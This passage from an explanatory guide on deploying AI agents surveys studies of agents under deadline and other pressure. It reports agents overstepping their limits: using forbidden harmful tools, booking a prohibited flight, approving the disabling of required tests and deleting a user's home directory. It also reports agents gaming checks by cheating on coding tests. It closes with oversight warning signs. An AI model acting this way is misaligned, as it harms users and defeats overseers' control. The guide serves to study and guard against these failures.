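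*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a test developed by Scale AI with several partners, measured how often agents took a forbidden shortcut. Each task came with a safe tool and a harmful one, and the instructions explained what damage the harmful tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. Up to 12 messages then put the agent under increasing pressure of one of six kinds: a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's operation, the prospect of more power, or weaker oversight. The strongest deadline messages left less than an hour.

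The table shows how often the 12 models used the harmful tool on average, with the results for four of them.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

Three of these models looked almost equally safe without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than six times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4 to use the harmful tool. A team that tests agents only without pressure could easily choose a less safe model.

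The size of the increase is harder to interpret. A run could last 156 turns, and only the first 12 were free of pressure. Agents under pressure therefore also had more chances to give in and had seen the safe tool fail more often. The averages combine all six kinds of pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of deadlines. The tools were simulated, and because the safe one never worked, an agent could finish the task only by doing harm. At the invented shop, the permitted tool usually works, and when it doesn't, the agent can ask an employee.

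Whether the agent still has a permitted way to finish seems to matter a great deal. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. When it found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, it booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it again had no permitted option, but it refused. Across the study's tasks, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71 to 55 percent under high pressure. The researchers note that nothing real was at stake in their simulation.

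In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) set up a similar conflict for 12 purchasing agents, most built on models that anyone can download. A regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. Pressure from employees, who might cite a deadline, a tight budget or their own authority, greatly reduced compliance. But the certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver and the others two or three days, so obeying the rule could mean missing the deadline.

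In *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), urgency alone rarely led agents to overstep their authority when they had a permitted way to proceed. The experiment used simulated office and software work, and separately varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority, and whether an unauthorized action was available. When an unauthorized action was available and the limits had dropped out of the agent's summary of earlier work, agents took the action in 55 percent of runs. Restoring the limits reduced this to zero, even with the action still available.

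An agent that loses a rule from its notes can do the same damage as one that defies the rule. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a builder of coding agents describes thousands of sub-agents that lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The study recommends enforcing limits on high-risk actions outside the agent's instructions, for example by intercepting its tool calls. The shop's daily refund limit already works this way.

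#### Newer models

The best current models resist unsafe requests much better. In tests by Wu, Pappu and colleagues, a scripted teammate repeatedly pushed the model to take a shortcut that could cause harm. Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each passed at least 93 percent of these tests, and models with downloadable weights passed 75 percent on average.

The exceptions are relevant to deadlines, though. In one task, a teammate who wanted to ship software on time switched off a faulty test and asked for approval. Claude Opus 5.5 approved this three times, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It refused every time in a similar task where the check protected people with a sesame allergy, so it seems to have judged for itself which rules mattered.

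Such approvals were more common when other teammates supported the request. In a related task, Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required test in 22 percent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 percent when four or more backed the request. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it.

Agents may resist pressure better when they have a clear condition for acting. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested whether users could pressure agents into making a change without valid verification. Two GPT-6 models made no unverified changes in 960 conversations each, and they still carried out at least 98 percent of verified requests. A much smaller model, Ministral 3B, made unverified changes for 36 percent of users who claimed authority.

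Other results differ widely. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) found that agents under time pressure and pressure from authority often followed the required steps less than 20 to 30 percent of the time in privacy and software-operations tasks. Their failures included skipping backups. But in three puzzle games, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that stressful instructions affected cheating less than the researchers had expected. The shop couldn't predict its own agent's behavior from either result.

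Asking the agent wouldn't settle it either, because a model's answers can differ greatly from its actions. Ozer and Nti also presented models with 200 written dilemmas each, some of them involving time pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in these dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs. The pressure in those runs came from repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, so they don't measure the effect of deadlines. In 280 further runs, one added sentence told agents to follow the instructions when a test contradicted them and to report the conflict, and none of them cheated.

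The shop can run its own experiment in a copy of its system that has no access to real money. It would give the agent the same 100 tasks in four versions, with or without a deadline and with the permitted tool working or broken. If violations rise only when the tool is broken, the shop should give the agent an easy way to report that it can't finish. If they rise with the deadline alone, the shop should keep deadlines out of the agent's instructions or choose another model.

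It should repeat the experiment whenever it changes the model, and some runs should be long. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) followed agents through 30 periods of work. As their performance targets rose, some began to break rules they had obeyed at first.

### Warning signs

Tiers that worked at launch can weaken gradually. Four trends should prompt the shop to look for a design fault, although each can have a harmless cause.

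| Warning sign | What to count | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| More requests carry the label "urgent" | The share with the label, and how many of those a reviewer confirms | A real incident, such as a product recall |
| Standing permissions accumulate | Permissions in force, and how many have no end date | The shop has added agents or staff |
| Timeouts let requests through | Actions that went ahead without a verdict, by hour and stakes level | A short outage at a security vendor |
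| Reviewers spend less time | Median seconds per request, beside the share of planted errors caught | A clearer approval screen |

If the urgent label appeared on 50 of 1,000 requests last month and 80 of 1,000 this month, the rise is probably not chance. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 times. The shop should then check how many of the 80 were really urgent. Honest sellers may be using the label more because they have noticed that it gets them paid sooner. The ceiling on emergency use won't catch this, because it covers only declared emergencies.

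Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had standing permissions, so growth in their number is normal. The shop should worry when permissions outlast the work they were granted for. It can cancel any that nobody has used for 30 days and see who asks for them back.

**Timeouts.** Even if only 50 of 10,000 actions time out, a large share of the high-stakes traffic goes unchecked if 40 of those timeouts fall on large payouts. A single timeout that lets a high-stakes request through is reason enough to change the setting.

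**Review time.** Faster reviews are welcome if reviewers still catch the planted errors. If the catch rate falls too, they are probably reading less. The shop should also track the size of each request, because a reviewer who spends the same 30 seconds on a request three times as long gives each part a third of the time. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, participants who preferred to check AI-written work in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short.

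Several of these trends can appear together when an agent produces work faster than people can examine it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight reaching capacity before people can intervene.

Before launch, the shop should decide what level of each measure will trigger a redesign and who can order one. A team that picks the threshold after the numbers have worsened will be tempted to set it just above them. One developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* admitted that everyone knew the risks, but said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". While the shop makes repairs, it can hold sellers' payouts the same way it holds refunds.
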